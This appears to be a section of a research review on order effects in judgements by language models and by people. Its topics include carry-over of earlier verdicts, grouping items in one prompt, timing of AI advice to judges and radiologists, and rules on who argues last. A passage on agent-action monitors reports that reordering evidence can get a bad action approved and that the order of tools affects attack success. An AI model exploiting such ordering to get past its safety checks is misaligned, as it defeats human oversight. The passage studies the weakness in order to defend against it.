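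The position of a flaw seems to matter less in short pieces of code. *SoK* (2025) found no significant effect of position within single functions. This is compatible with the result for whole files, since the end of a function is usually close to its beginning.

Sovrano and colleagues also split files into smaller pieces. When they used the best size for each model and kind of flaw, the share of flaws found rose by more than 37% on average. That figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the smaller pieces produced. Splitting can also hide flaws that involve several functions. If one piece contains the code that receives a user's input and another contains the code that fails to check it, neither may look dangerous.

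A model may also report the most obvious flaw and stop. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) put one, three, five or nine flaws into files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, got 30–40% fewer files exactly right when they contained many flaws than when they contained one. But a test that requires the model to identify every flaw becomes harder with each flaw added. A model that found each flaw 90% of the time, independently of the others, would find all nine in only 39% of files, so the drop is weak evidence that models stop early.

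These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and none establishes how the leading models of late 2026 perform at the end of a long file.

### A conversation full of earlier verdicts

Even a model that reads every file perfectly may judge the tenth differently because of its verdicts on the first nine. Temkit tested this with 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the open Llama and Qwen families. The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice.

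There were 63 test items, 21 of each kind. The models judged each one in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns, in which the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit constructed these histories and presented the earlier answers as the model's own, although the model had not produced them. Each condition ran up to ten times, for a total of 84,088 responses.

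The score for the effect of history averaged 5.4 percentage points. In 15.3% of comparisons, the majority verdict differed from the one reached in a fresh conversation. Majority verdicts changed most often in code review (29%), compared with comments (11%) and meals (6%). Chance probably explains only a few of these changes, because repeated runs in a fresh conversation agreed about 97% of the time.

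The average obscures a more surprising pattern in the separate scores. Temkit's score measures the change in "no" answers after a mostly negative or balanced history, but the change in "yes" answers after a mostly positive one.

| Earlier verdicts | Change from a fresh conversation |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "No" 11.3 points less often |
| Half "no" and half "yes" | "No" 10.1 points less often |
| 90% "yes" | "Yes" 5.3 points more often |

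All three histories therefore moved the models towards "yes". The overall average is smaller than two of the three shifts because the scores have opposite signs and partly cancel out.

Temkit concludes instead that a history pulls the next verdict towards its majority and that negative histories pull harder. This appears to be a sign error. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude comment in all ten fresh conversations, but approved it in all ten after a mostly negative history. The paper scores this change towards approval as −1. In a separate test on code, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 13% in a fresh conversation, and both negative and positive histories raised it.

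The models may have become less strict. A third of the test items were meant to be clearly good, but GPT-4.1 Nano initially tended to reject nearly all the code. The verdicts in the histories were accurate and included some approvals, so they could have helped the model judge what was acceptable. Temkit measured how far verdicts moved, not whether they became more accurate, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

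### Uncertain items, length and placement

The average score was 13.5 points for items on which a model's fresh verdicts were most divided and 4.1 points for items on which they were unanimous. This kind of effect is therefore concentrated in borderline cases, where a reviewer's judgement matters most. The average was 12 to 13 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, but about 4 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. One small model, Qwen3 4B, had a small average score in the opposite direction.

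Fifty earlier turns had no more effect than five, except that the directly measured probability of "yes" kept rising between 5 and 50 turns in Llama 3.2 3B, most of all after a positive history. Temkit did not test fewer than five turns, so one or two may be enough to produce the effect.

To test for recency, Temkit put five mostly negative turns at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout it. The other 45 turns were balanced. The test covered only two models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. The average shifts were 36, 39 and 38 points respectively, a difference well within chance. This gives no sign of recency, but the test could hardly have detected it, because the five negative turns seem to have added almost nothing. On the same code items, a fully balanced 50-turn history had already shifted the two models by 30 and 45 points.

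Most of the shift occurred only when the earlier turns were judgements. When Temkit replaced them with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama. Conversation length alone therefore can't explain the larger shifts.

The study has other important limits. It has only one author, and a 100-token limit on replies left the models little or no room to reason. About 7% of replies contained no clear "yes" or "no", including 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Temkit calculated that the standardised effect would shrink from 0.17 to 0.025, almost zero, if all the missing answers counted against the finding, and would grow to 0.32 if they all counted in its favour. Neither extreme is likely, and leaving out Opus did not change the overall figure.

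### Accepting one proposal after rejecting another

Temkit's histories were artificial, but in Li and Ding's *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), the models built up their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one prompt. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a pattern of alternation like that in the asylum decisions.

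Up to 3.4 points of that gap could come from the slight bias towards alternation that also affects comparisons within a single jury, since each batch contains every proposal only once. Li and Ding's statistical model allows for this by estimating the quality of each proposal separately:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + effect of the previous verdicts + effect of being first + leniency in that batch

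An earlier acceptance still made all three judges less likely to accept the next proposal. Only the immediately preceding verdict affected Gemini's decisions, while the previous three affected Claude's. Because the order was random, runs of similar proposals can't explain the result, whereas runs of similar cases might explain such a pattern in court records.

Differences between whole batches may matter more than the previous verdict. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini would accept a proposal 67.5% of the time in a typical batch. Li and Ding's estimates imply that it would accept the same proposal about 41% of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter, and 86% of the time in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. The order of the proposals could have made the model stricter or more lenient throughout a batch, or the model could have varied by chance. Running the same order several times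 would separate these explanations.

### What the other items contribute

Developers often put many items in one prompt because it is cheaper. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much an item's verdict depends on the other items in the prompt. They had models judge whether comments were harmful, grade students' short answers and rate reviews, with 25 items in each prompt. They then shuffled the items into new groups.

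Regrouping changed 11–22% of decisions about harm and grades for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items, accounted for part of this, and regrouping accounted for the remaining 6.5 to 13.3 points. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6–15% of decisions. It changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions based on star ratings, where the right answer was usually clear.

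In one example, a student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." A small Qwen model marked this answer correct when graded alone and alongside one group of other students' answers, but only partly correct alongside two other groups. The model was highly confident each time, so its confidence did not show that the mark depended on the other answers.

Overall accuracy barely changed when the models judged items in groups instead of alone, because some items gained from their neighbours while others lost. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. Small influences can also change many decisions when items lie close to the pass mark. Under Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if half of all items pass, regrouping changes 4.5% of decisions when the surrounding items account for 1% of the variation in scores, and 14.4% when they account for 10%.

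Most of the variation came from an item's place in the prompt and the order of its neighbours. The choice of neighbours also mattered, and more than half of the changed decisions remained after a majority vote over nine orders of each group. Verdicts on items judged in groups also differed systematically from verdicts on items judged alone. A majority vote over 15 random groups disagreed with the single-item verdict in 8–18% of cases.

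An earlier study of search results by Nuo Chen and colleagues, which Temkit describes, pointed to a contrast effect. Seeing highly relevant documents first made models stricter when judging whether later ones were relevant to a query. Yao and colleagues found something similar when they placed a refund claim beside stronger ones.

Xie and Alanwar separated contrast from carry-over by editing the prompt. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another group, while keeping the texts the same, changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbouring texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. Both the earlier items and the verdicts on them therefore influence later decisions. Reordering an item's neighbours changed 4% of decisions on the first item in a group, which the model judges before writing any other verdict, compared with 10–12% on later items.

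Long conversations can also make a model less accurate without pushing its verdicts in one direction. Temkit cites Laban and colleagues, who found that performance declined as conversations grew longer, and Hankache and colleagues, who reported accuracy losses of up to 73% when earlier material remained in the context. A model's fiftieth verdict may be worse than its first even if the earlier verdicts were balanced. To tell this decline from a carry-over effect, researchers need to know the right answers as well as how often the verdicts change.

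## People who decide with a model's advice

Most of the experiments with models end with the model's verdict. In courts and arbitration, a person usually makes the final decision, and the model supplies research, a recommendation or a draft. People who record their own view before seeing the model's work tend to be less influenced by it, but experiments have had mixed results on whether this makes their final decisions more accurate.

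### What courts and arbitrators disclose

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (16%). The share of all federal judges who have used AI in their work is much less certain, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had used it, the share for the whole sample would be 14%.

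The survey's main findings don't cover whether judges read the filings or the tool's output first, which probably depends on the task. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges using AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, some early adopters use AI to summarise long filings. A judge who reads such a summary before the filing starts with the model's selection of facts.

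Quebec's courts have adopted guidelines that come close to a rule about order. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence or draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). The judge's reasoning therefore has to come before the model's edits. But judges may also use AI to find information in a specified set of sources, so a model could still influence which passages they read first. In England and Wales, the principle in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) is that AI should support judicial decisions, not replace them, which is compatible with judges reasoning either before or after they see a model's output.

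The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private provider of dispute resolution, publishes a more detailed sequence for its AI Arbitrator, which handles two-party construction disputes on documents alone. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files first, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. A respondent with a counterclaim may then file a reply on the counterclaim. The model makes a "preliminary decision" and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite.

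According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties check the model's summaries of their submissions. The arbitrator then receives summaries of the key issues, analyses of those issues and finally the draft award. The parties see neither the analyses nor the draft.

None of this establishes whether the arbitrator reads the filings before the model's analysis, and neither does *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's June 2026 statement about the human role. Under the association's *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR*, arbitrators should rely on "direct review of evidence", which they could do before or after reading the analysis. The association stresses that a human always decides, but its chief technology officer described the concept as "to let the AI lead" (quoted in Suttle, 2026, *Judge Dread?*). The award is normally due within five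 business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, which could tempt a busy arbitrator to start from the draft.

In Los Angeles, researchers and court staff have built a prototype for screening debt claims. When a defendant doesn't respond, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, and court staff spend about four minutes checking each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment entirely. The prototype marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the relevant passages. On the published screen, its recommendation appears above the question that the reviewer has to answer.

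Officials in Catalonia also see the advice first. A system called RisCanvi scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and officials then confirm or modify its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time.

### Advice before or after a first view

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw an AI tool's estimates together with each X-ray. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

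The radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the tool disagreed with them, they rarely revised their diagnosis and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Both groups spent about the same time on the task. The tool was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its estimates at the start helped only marginally because the radiologists who did so also followed its wrong advice. Timing had little effect on agreement for critical or life-threatening findings.

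The study divided only 19 people between two groups, so one or two unusually trusting radiologists could have changed the result. The measure of accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it, and they chose many X-rays on which the panel disagreed. Some of the advice counted as wrong may therefore have been defensible.

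The radiologists' provisional diagnosis was an interim judgement, and it seems to have acted as an anchor. In the Polish criminal cases, an interim rating instead pushed the final rating towards the later material, possibly because that material was new evidence. The radiologists received only a second opinion on an X-ray they had already examined, which may be easier to dismiss than new evidence.

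Agudo and colleagues tested how the timing of an invented AI system's assessment affects lay people's judgements in criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three cases, each with seven testimonies that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. One group gave their own judgement before confirming or modifying the system's assessment, and the other group gave theirs afterwards. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The system was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The table shows how many people in each group judged the third case correctly.

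| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, then advice | 66% | 43% |
| Advice, then own judgement | 34% | 37% |

Agudo and colleagues' experiment gives little evidence that judging first protected the final decision. They emphasise the accuracy of people's own judgements, which was 66% in the group that judged before seeing the model's advice and 37% in the other group. But the first group's accuracy fell to 43% once it had seen the advice. The two groups' final accuracy differed by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

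Only 25 of the 150 people gave the same wrong answer as the system when they confirmed or modified its assessment. Judging from the published counts, 67 chose "medium". Agudo and colleagues count "medium" as an error, but it could be a reasonable compromise for someone who doesn't know how reliable the system is and has just seen it get two cases right.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and people gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. Wrong advice moved these judgements towards the middle. When the testimonies indicated innocence, people who had not seen the advice put the probability of guilt at 18, and those who had seen it put it at 28. When the testimonies indicated guilt, the figures were 80 without the advice and 71 with it. When people confirmed or modified the advice, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right, so judging first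 again gave no clear protection.

Correct advice made no reliable difference in this experiment, and Agudo and colleagues infer that it is less beneficial than it may seem. But the cases were a poor test of this because the researchers had deliberately made the evidence one-sided. Most people were already near the correct end of the scale, so correct advice could not improve their judgments much. In the first experiment, where the cases were more ambiguous, 63% of people who had seen correct advice judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

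Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen (2019) in which people predicted outcomes for defendants awaiting trial, and were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish resisted wrong advice better if they had answered before seeing it. But Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier study of their own, with a setup similar to Green and Chen's, that found no effect of timing on anchoring or performance.

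The experiment by Worledge and colleagues is closer to court work, but it varied whether people had advice rather than when they saw it. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed real debt claims, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant made the right decision on a requirement 5.3 percentage points more often than those without it and took about 26% less time. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. A third group that answered before seeing the recommendation would have shown whether timing mattered and how much of the time saving remained when people answered first.

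The form of the help may matter as much as its timing. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, cited by Worledge and colleagues, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the original text, which a summary can replace.

### When following advice is reasonable

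Suppose a caseworker is right in 80% of cases and a model in 90%, and their errors are independent. If the caseworker always follows the model, 18 decisions in every 100 change from wrong to right and 8 change from right to wrong. Those 8 errors may be serious for the people affected, but they don't show that the caseworker was biased, because following the advice prevented more errors than it caused.

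In a study by Worledge and colleagues, students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's errors, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones. Relying too little on the assistant can also reduce accuracy. On whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time, students using it 91%, and students without it 90%.

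Researchers often measure the influence of advice as the share of the distance that a person moves towards it. For example, someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway, a score of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reported an average score of 0.51 and found that advice had more influence under time pressure. The paper treats this measure as a proxy for anchoring. But if the expert and the model are equally accurate and make independent errors, moving halfway gives the best estimate. The greater influence under time pressure could also be reasonable if haste makes the expert's own estimate less reliable.

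High agreement is similarly ambiguous, because officials may often reach the same assessment as the model on their own. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi as a possible case of excessive compliance, partly because only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend, but a group with that rate could still be much riskier than the rest.

A better test keeps the evidence and the advice the same and changes only when the advice arrives. Under Bayes' rule, the final decision should be the same either way, so the lower agreement among radiologists who diagnosed first suggests that something besides the content of the advice affected them. It doesn't show which group relied on the tool appropriately. Since the tool was more accurate than the radiologists, those who diagnosed first may have given it too little weight.

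Only one of the two groups recorded a provisional diagnosis, so they also differed in more than timing. A third group could examine each X-ray before seeing the advice without writing anything down. If it agreed with the tool as often as the group that saw the advice at once, the written diagnosis would be the likely cause of the difference between the original two groups. Researchers could also vary the tool's accuracy and tell participants how accurate it is. Reasonable reliance should fall when the tool is less accurate, while the effect of pure anchoring would stay the same.

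### Risk scores in real courts

American courts have used risk scores for years to help judges decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence. Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas, not language models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence, including the first randomised field trial. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. Judges with access to the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not make wrongly strict or wrongly lenient decisions at significantly different rates from judges without it.

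The 70% figure is weak evidence of influence, because judges would often have made the recommended decision anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who either complies with the recommendation or makes the decision they would have made without it. Under this model, if judges would have made the recommended decision in 60% of cases without seeing it, they would need to comply in only 25% of cases to reach 70% agreement (25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%).

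The trial's null result has limits too, because the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. Outcomes such as a new arrest occurred in about 30% of cases. If half the cases had a score, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points between the groups in an outcome that common. In the 2025 paper's model, judges can also become more responsive as more of their cases carry a score. If they do, a trial that provides scores in only some of a judge's cases could underestimate the effect of providing them in all.

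The judges may also have had little to learn from the score. In one analysis of the trial data, the score's recommendations alone were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, mostly by being too strict. A review of six pretrial tools found that a tool rated a defendant who went on to miss court or be arrested as riskier than one who did neither between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

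Observational studies are more favourable to risk tools, but their evidence is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced the tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia, for example, the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

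Departing from a model's advice can make a decision better or worse. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some made better decisions than the algorithm, and those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study in which Black offenders' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders. Ho, one of the researchers, suggests that judges pause and reconsider when they depart from the advice. This could reduce biased departures, but requiring a pause only when judges disagree with the advice would also make wrong advice harder to reject.

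These results may not apply to a draft judgment. A risk score is only a category or a number, so the judge still has to supply the reasons. A draft award comes with an account of the facts and a conclusion that fits it, which could shape how the arbitrator reads the filings. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that helped them check the evidence could reduce this. The field trials also compared having a score with having none, so they don't show whether judges should see the score before or after the file.

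### When one order effect feeds another

In an arbitration, the order of the filings could affect the model's draft, and the draft could then affect the arbitrator who reads it first. This is an inference from separate experiments. Suttle and Lillis reversed the parties' arguments but had no human judge. Fogliato and colleagues and Agudo and colleagues varied when people saw the advice, but not the order of the material it was based on.

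Suppose a dispute is evenly balanced, and an arbitrator working alone would find for the claimant half the time. The claimant files the last reply, which raises the share of the model's drafts that favour the claimant from 50% to 60%. If the arbitrator adopts the draft's conclusion in 40% of cases and decides independently in the rest, the claimant wins 54% of the time (40% of 60% plus 60% of 50%). The 10-point order effect in the drafts therefore raises the claimant's share of awards by 4 points.

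The arbitrator may also give more weight to the last filing. If this alone would raise the claimant's chances from 50% to 55%, the two effects together produce a win rate of 57%. In general:

total order effect = share of drafts adopted × model's order effect + share decided independently × arbitrator's order effect

A model could therefore also reduce the overall effect of order. In the Polish cases, the order of the evidence changed GPT-5.2's ratings much less than people's. An arbitrator who often adopted such a model's conclusions would be less affected by the order of the filings than one working alone, but would still be exposed to the model's other errors.

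The formula optimistically assumes that the draft has no influence on the cases the arbitrator decides independently. A draft that presents the claimant's account as the natural one could make the respondent's evidence look weaker, even to an arbitrator who reads every page. A prosecutor's sentencing demand similarly influenced defence lawyers' own recommendations.

An effect like this would also tend to favour the same side in every case. Under the AAA's rules, the claimant has the last word unless there is a counterclaim. Some arbitrators might lean towards the first filing and others towards the last, which would partly cancel out across many cases, but a single model that drafted every award would lean the same way each time. Because the parties never see the draft, they couldn't point out that it followed the last filing too closely.

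How a system prepares the material could weaken or remove this effect. The AAA's published documents don't give the order in which its model reads the submissions, and a system that analyses each issue separately may not read the last filing last. The assistant for debt claims retrieves only the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to a requirement. The order of the original file may therefore hardly matter there, although the order of the retrieved pages still could.

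An experiment could measure how much of a model's order effect reaches an arbitrator's decision. Researchers would have a model draft two awards for the same dispute, one from each order of the final submissions. Each arbitrator would receive one of the drafts at random, either before or after reading the filings, and all arbitrators would read the filings in the same order. Researchers would then compare the final awards based on one draft with those based on the other. If the difference were smaller among arbitrators who read the filings first, seeing the draft early would be part of the cause.

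## Legal rules on the order of argument and what is seen first

Arbitration rules set who files last, and court rules set who speaks last and what judges and jurors may see before they decide. Some of these rules rest on a guess about order effects and others on ideas of fairness, but researchers have tested few of them directly, on people or on models.

### The last word

Under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure's *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015), which American federal courts follow, the prosecution argues first, the defence argues next, and the prosecution then replies. Section 258 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure also lets the prosecutor reply, but gives the defendant the last word. The court must ask the defendant for any final comments, even if a defence lawyer has already spoken. According to Engel and colleagues, German courts have extended this right to defence lawyers,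 who can speak again after the prosecutor's reply and go back over all the evidence.

The drafters of Rule 29.1 wrote that defendants should know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether and how to reply. This is a good reason for the prosecution to go first, but it doesn't explain why it also goes last. The usual explanation is that the prosecution has the burden of proof. Under a rule published by the Tennessee Courts, for example, the state opens and closes the argument because it has to prove its case, as long as the defendant can fully answer everything it argues. The German rule rests on the intuition that decision-makers are most influenced by what they hear last.

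In 2021, the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules, which proposes changes to the American rules, considered abolishing the prosecution's reply. Its agenda papers (2021) include the article behind the proposal, John Mitchell's *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (2000). Mitchell argues that if the reply makes up for the heavy burden of proof, it must help the prosecution. But the burden is heavy to protect innocent people, so a rule that makes it easier to meet works against that purpose.

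Mitchell also describes an argument for the reply that doesn't depend on the burden of proof. If the prosecutor's last speech breaks the rules, a convicted defendant can appeal, but the prosecution has no remedy if the defence breaks the rules in its last speech. By that logic, the side that couldn't correct a mistake later should speak last.

The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules dropped the proposal. Its *Minutes* (2021) record that one participant cited the burden of proof and another saw no clear difference between the prosecution's reply and the reply briefs that courts accept in appeals and civil cases. More than half of the federal circuits bar the prosecution from raising new topics in its reply. That limit protects defendants from surprise arguments but not from a recency effect, which could occur even if the prosecutor only repeated earlier arguments.

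Courts also stop the prosecution from saving its whole argument for the end. Justia's *United States v. Smith* (2020) summarises an appeal in which the judges upheld the conviction but held that the government could not skip its first speech and keep its reply, because this made it harder for the defendant to answer. Tennessee lets a defendant prevent the state's reply by giving up the defence's own speech, which ends the argument after the state's first speech.

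The evidence that the last word matters to jurors is indirect. Engel and colleagues found a large recency effect in their theft case, but they changed the order of the evidence, not of the closing speeches. Besides the last word, Rule 29.1 gives the prosecution two speeches to the defence's one and a chance to answer specific points. If convictions rose when the prosecution could reply, the cause might be repetition or a good answer rather than speaking last. An experiment could separate these causes by having the prosecutor repeat the same points either just before or just after the defence speaks, and adding a third version in which the prosecutor answers the defence.

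Speaking last may not help every defendant. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) compared the verdicts that language models acting as jurors gave with and without a statement from the defendant, and found that a statement did not always lead to a milder verdict. The study did not test whether the statement's place in the order mattered.

### Choosing which error to risk

If a reviewer gives extra weight to whatever comes last and nobody can remove this effect, the choice of who goes last determines which kind of mistake the reviewer makes more often. Engel and colleagues favour the German rule because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal.

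The same reasoning applies to a model that approves software changes. Suppose it reviews 1,000 borderline changes, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, and the order of the arguments shifts its approval rate by 10 percentage points.

| | Case for approval last | Objections last |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes approved | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sound changes blocked | 90 of 900 | 180 of 900 |

Putting the objections last prevents 10 harmful approvals but blocks 90 more sound changes. It is worthwhile only if approving a flawed change costs more than nine times as much as blocking a sound one. In general, the threshold is:

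(shift for sound changes × number of sound changes) ÷ (shift for flawed changes × number of flawed changes)

A flaw in a security-critical system could easily do more harm than nine needless delays, but a flaw in a change to a button's colour probably wouldn't.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 borderline benefit claims, half of them valid, and order again shifts its decisions by 10 percentage points. Putting the claimant's case last prevents 50 wrongful denials and adds 50 wrongful payments. The claimant should go last if a wrongful denial does more harm than a wrongful payment, as it often would when the claimant needs the money for rent.

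The burden of proof is a poor guide to who should speak last. Someone who proposes a software change normally has to show that it is safe, so the American reasoning would give that person the last word. This would make flawed changes easier to approve and so weaken the protection that the burden provides. Mitchell makes the same objection to the prosecution's reply. The proposer may also get the last word without anyone planning it. A reviewer objects, the proposer or a coding agent answers, and the reviewer decides again with the answer as the most recent text.

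A rule based on the human results could backfire when applied to models. In the appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, most of the models with a clear positional preference favoured the party presented second, but two favoured the party presented first, so giving a vulnerable party the last word would put it at a disadvantage with those two. Each party also made only one argument, so the results don't show what a reply would add. Anyone who wants to use the German rule with a model would first need to run swap tests on similar cases to find out which position helps.

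### Letting neither side choose the order

In many automated reviews, whoever submits a request also arranges the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested seven models that decide whether to allow a software agent's proposed action, block it or refer it to the user. Reordering the same evidence changed the decisions of the most stable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 7% of 98 proposed actions, and those of the other six on 17% to 91%. For the three most stable models, every change was between allowing and blocking. A requester who could try several orders might therefore find one that gets a bad action approved.

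A fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, takes this choice away from the requester but isn't necessarily neutral. Bounite and Iklassov also examined a test that measures how often attackers can misdirect an agent. Sorting the agent's list of tools forwards instead of backwards raised the success rate of attacks on three of seven agents, by up to 19 percentage points, because the naming system put the attackers' tools first. The gap between two agents was 0.4 points in one order and 12.6 in the other.

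A random order avoids a built-in advantage if nobody can reshuffle until they like the result. For tests of agents, Bounite and Iklassov propose generating the order from a number that the tester either takes from a public source of randomness or commits to in advance. An organisation that reviews claims could do the same and record the order it used.

Random order makes the treatment of parties fairer on average because it leaves any disadvantage from order to chance, but it doesn't make an individual verdict more reliable. In the experiment by Li and Ding, random order didn't stop one verdict from influencing the next. All three model judges received the same random orders, which is useful when comparing models because no judge can look better just by getting a more favorable order.

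Another option, which takes more computation, is to present each case in several random orders and accept a decision only if it stays the same. With three orders, Bounite and Iklassov reduced contradictory decisions about the same request from 3–47% of proposed actions, depending on the model, to 0–2%. The models then gave no decision on 5–65% of actions. People could review the undecided actions if they made up 5% of the total, but at 65% people would have to decide most actions themselves. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is right, since a model can make the same mistake in all three orders.

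### Alternating the evidence

Criminal courts usually hear the prosecution's witnesses before the defence's, although cross-examination lets each side challenge the other's witnesses along the way. Engel and colleagues point out that the prosecution must bring the charge first, but that this doesn't require it to present all its evidence before the defence can respond. The purpose of alternating between the sides would be to prevent either from building a complete story unopposed.

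Experiments on people only partly support this idea. Alternating the evidence led to an intermediate conviction rate in the theft case, but in the taxi case the side with the last item kept its advantage.

A mirrored order might work better than alternating. In the earlier example of the belief-adjustment model, with two equally strong items on each side, alternating cut the gap between the two possible orders from 0.56 to 0.31. The gap falls to 0.19 if one side presents the first and last items and the other presents both items in between. The side that goes last still has an advantage, but a smaller one. This prediction comes from a formula that doesn't fit all the human evidence, so it needs its own test.

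The experiments on models in legal cases presented each side's material as a block, so they provide no evidence on alternation. A practical way to alternate in a long file would be to arrange the material by issue, with each claim next to the other side's answer. In an insurance dispute, for example, both sides' evidence on the cause of a leak would come before both sides' evidence on the cost of repairs. The model wouldn't have to connect passages hundreds of pages apart, and the sides could take turns going last. But splitting an argument by issue can hide how its parts support one another. An experiment could compare blocks, strict alternation and arrangement by issue, reverse the order of the sides in each, and measure how much the verdict changes.

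### Keeping an open mind until the end

American judges commonly tell jurors to keep an open mind until they have heard all the evidence. Suttle and Lillis explain the underlying principle that someone who reaches a conclusion before hearing one of the parties can't give that party a fair hearing. The principle also had a practical purpose in its classical form, since a decision-maker who had heard everyone was more likely to be right.

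There is little evidence on whether such an instruction works. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* describes a study, reviewed by Lawson in 1968, in which a warning about the power of first impressions had some success in reducing primacy. But some experiments with mock jurors have found primacy and others recency. If people already give too much weight to what they hear last, a warning against first impressions could make them discount the early evidence even more.

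The instruction may also address a smaller problem than lawyers think. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* repeats a well-known claim that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. The theft experiment doesn't fit that claim, because the early differences between the groups' leanings had reversed by the end.

Some legal systems require an early assessment. Under section 203 of the German code, a court can open a trial only if it finds the accused sufficiently likely to be guilty. Engel and colleagues conclude from their experiments that legal systems need not worry about provisional assessments. Their conclusion is too reassuring, because an interim rating roughly doubled the order effect in the experiment with Polish judges, lawyers and lay people. None of these experiments reproduced the German procedure, in which judges assess the likelihood of guilt from the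 file before the trial.

General prompts that urge care or impartiality have had little reliable effect on order effects in models. An instruction to wait until the end before judging may be unnecessary for a model that receives the whole file at once, since it processes everything before it writes anything. The instruction becomes relevant when software feeds the model the file in parts and asks for a score after each. One remedy is to stop asking for these intermediate scores. Some experimental evidence supports this, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both showed a larger gap between the two orders when they had to give a rating halfway through.

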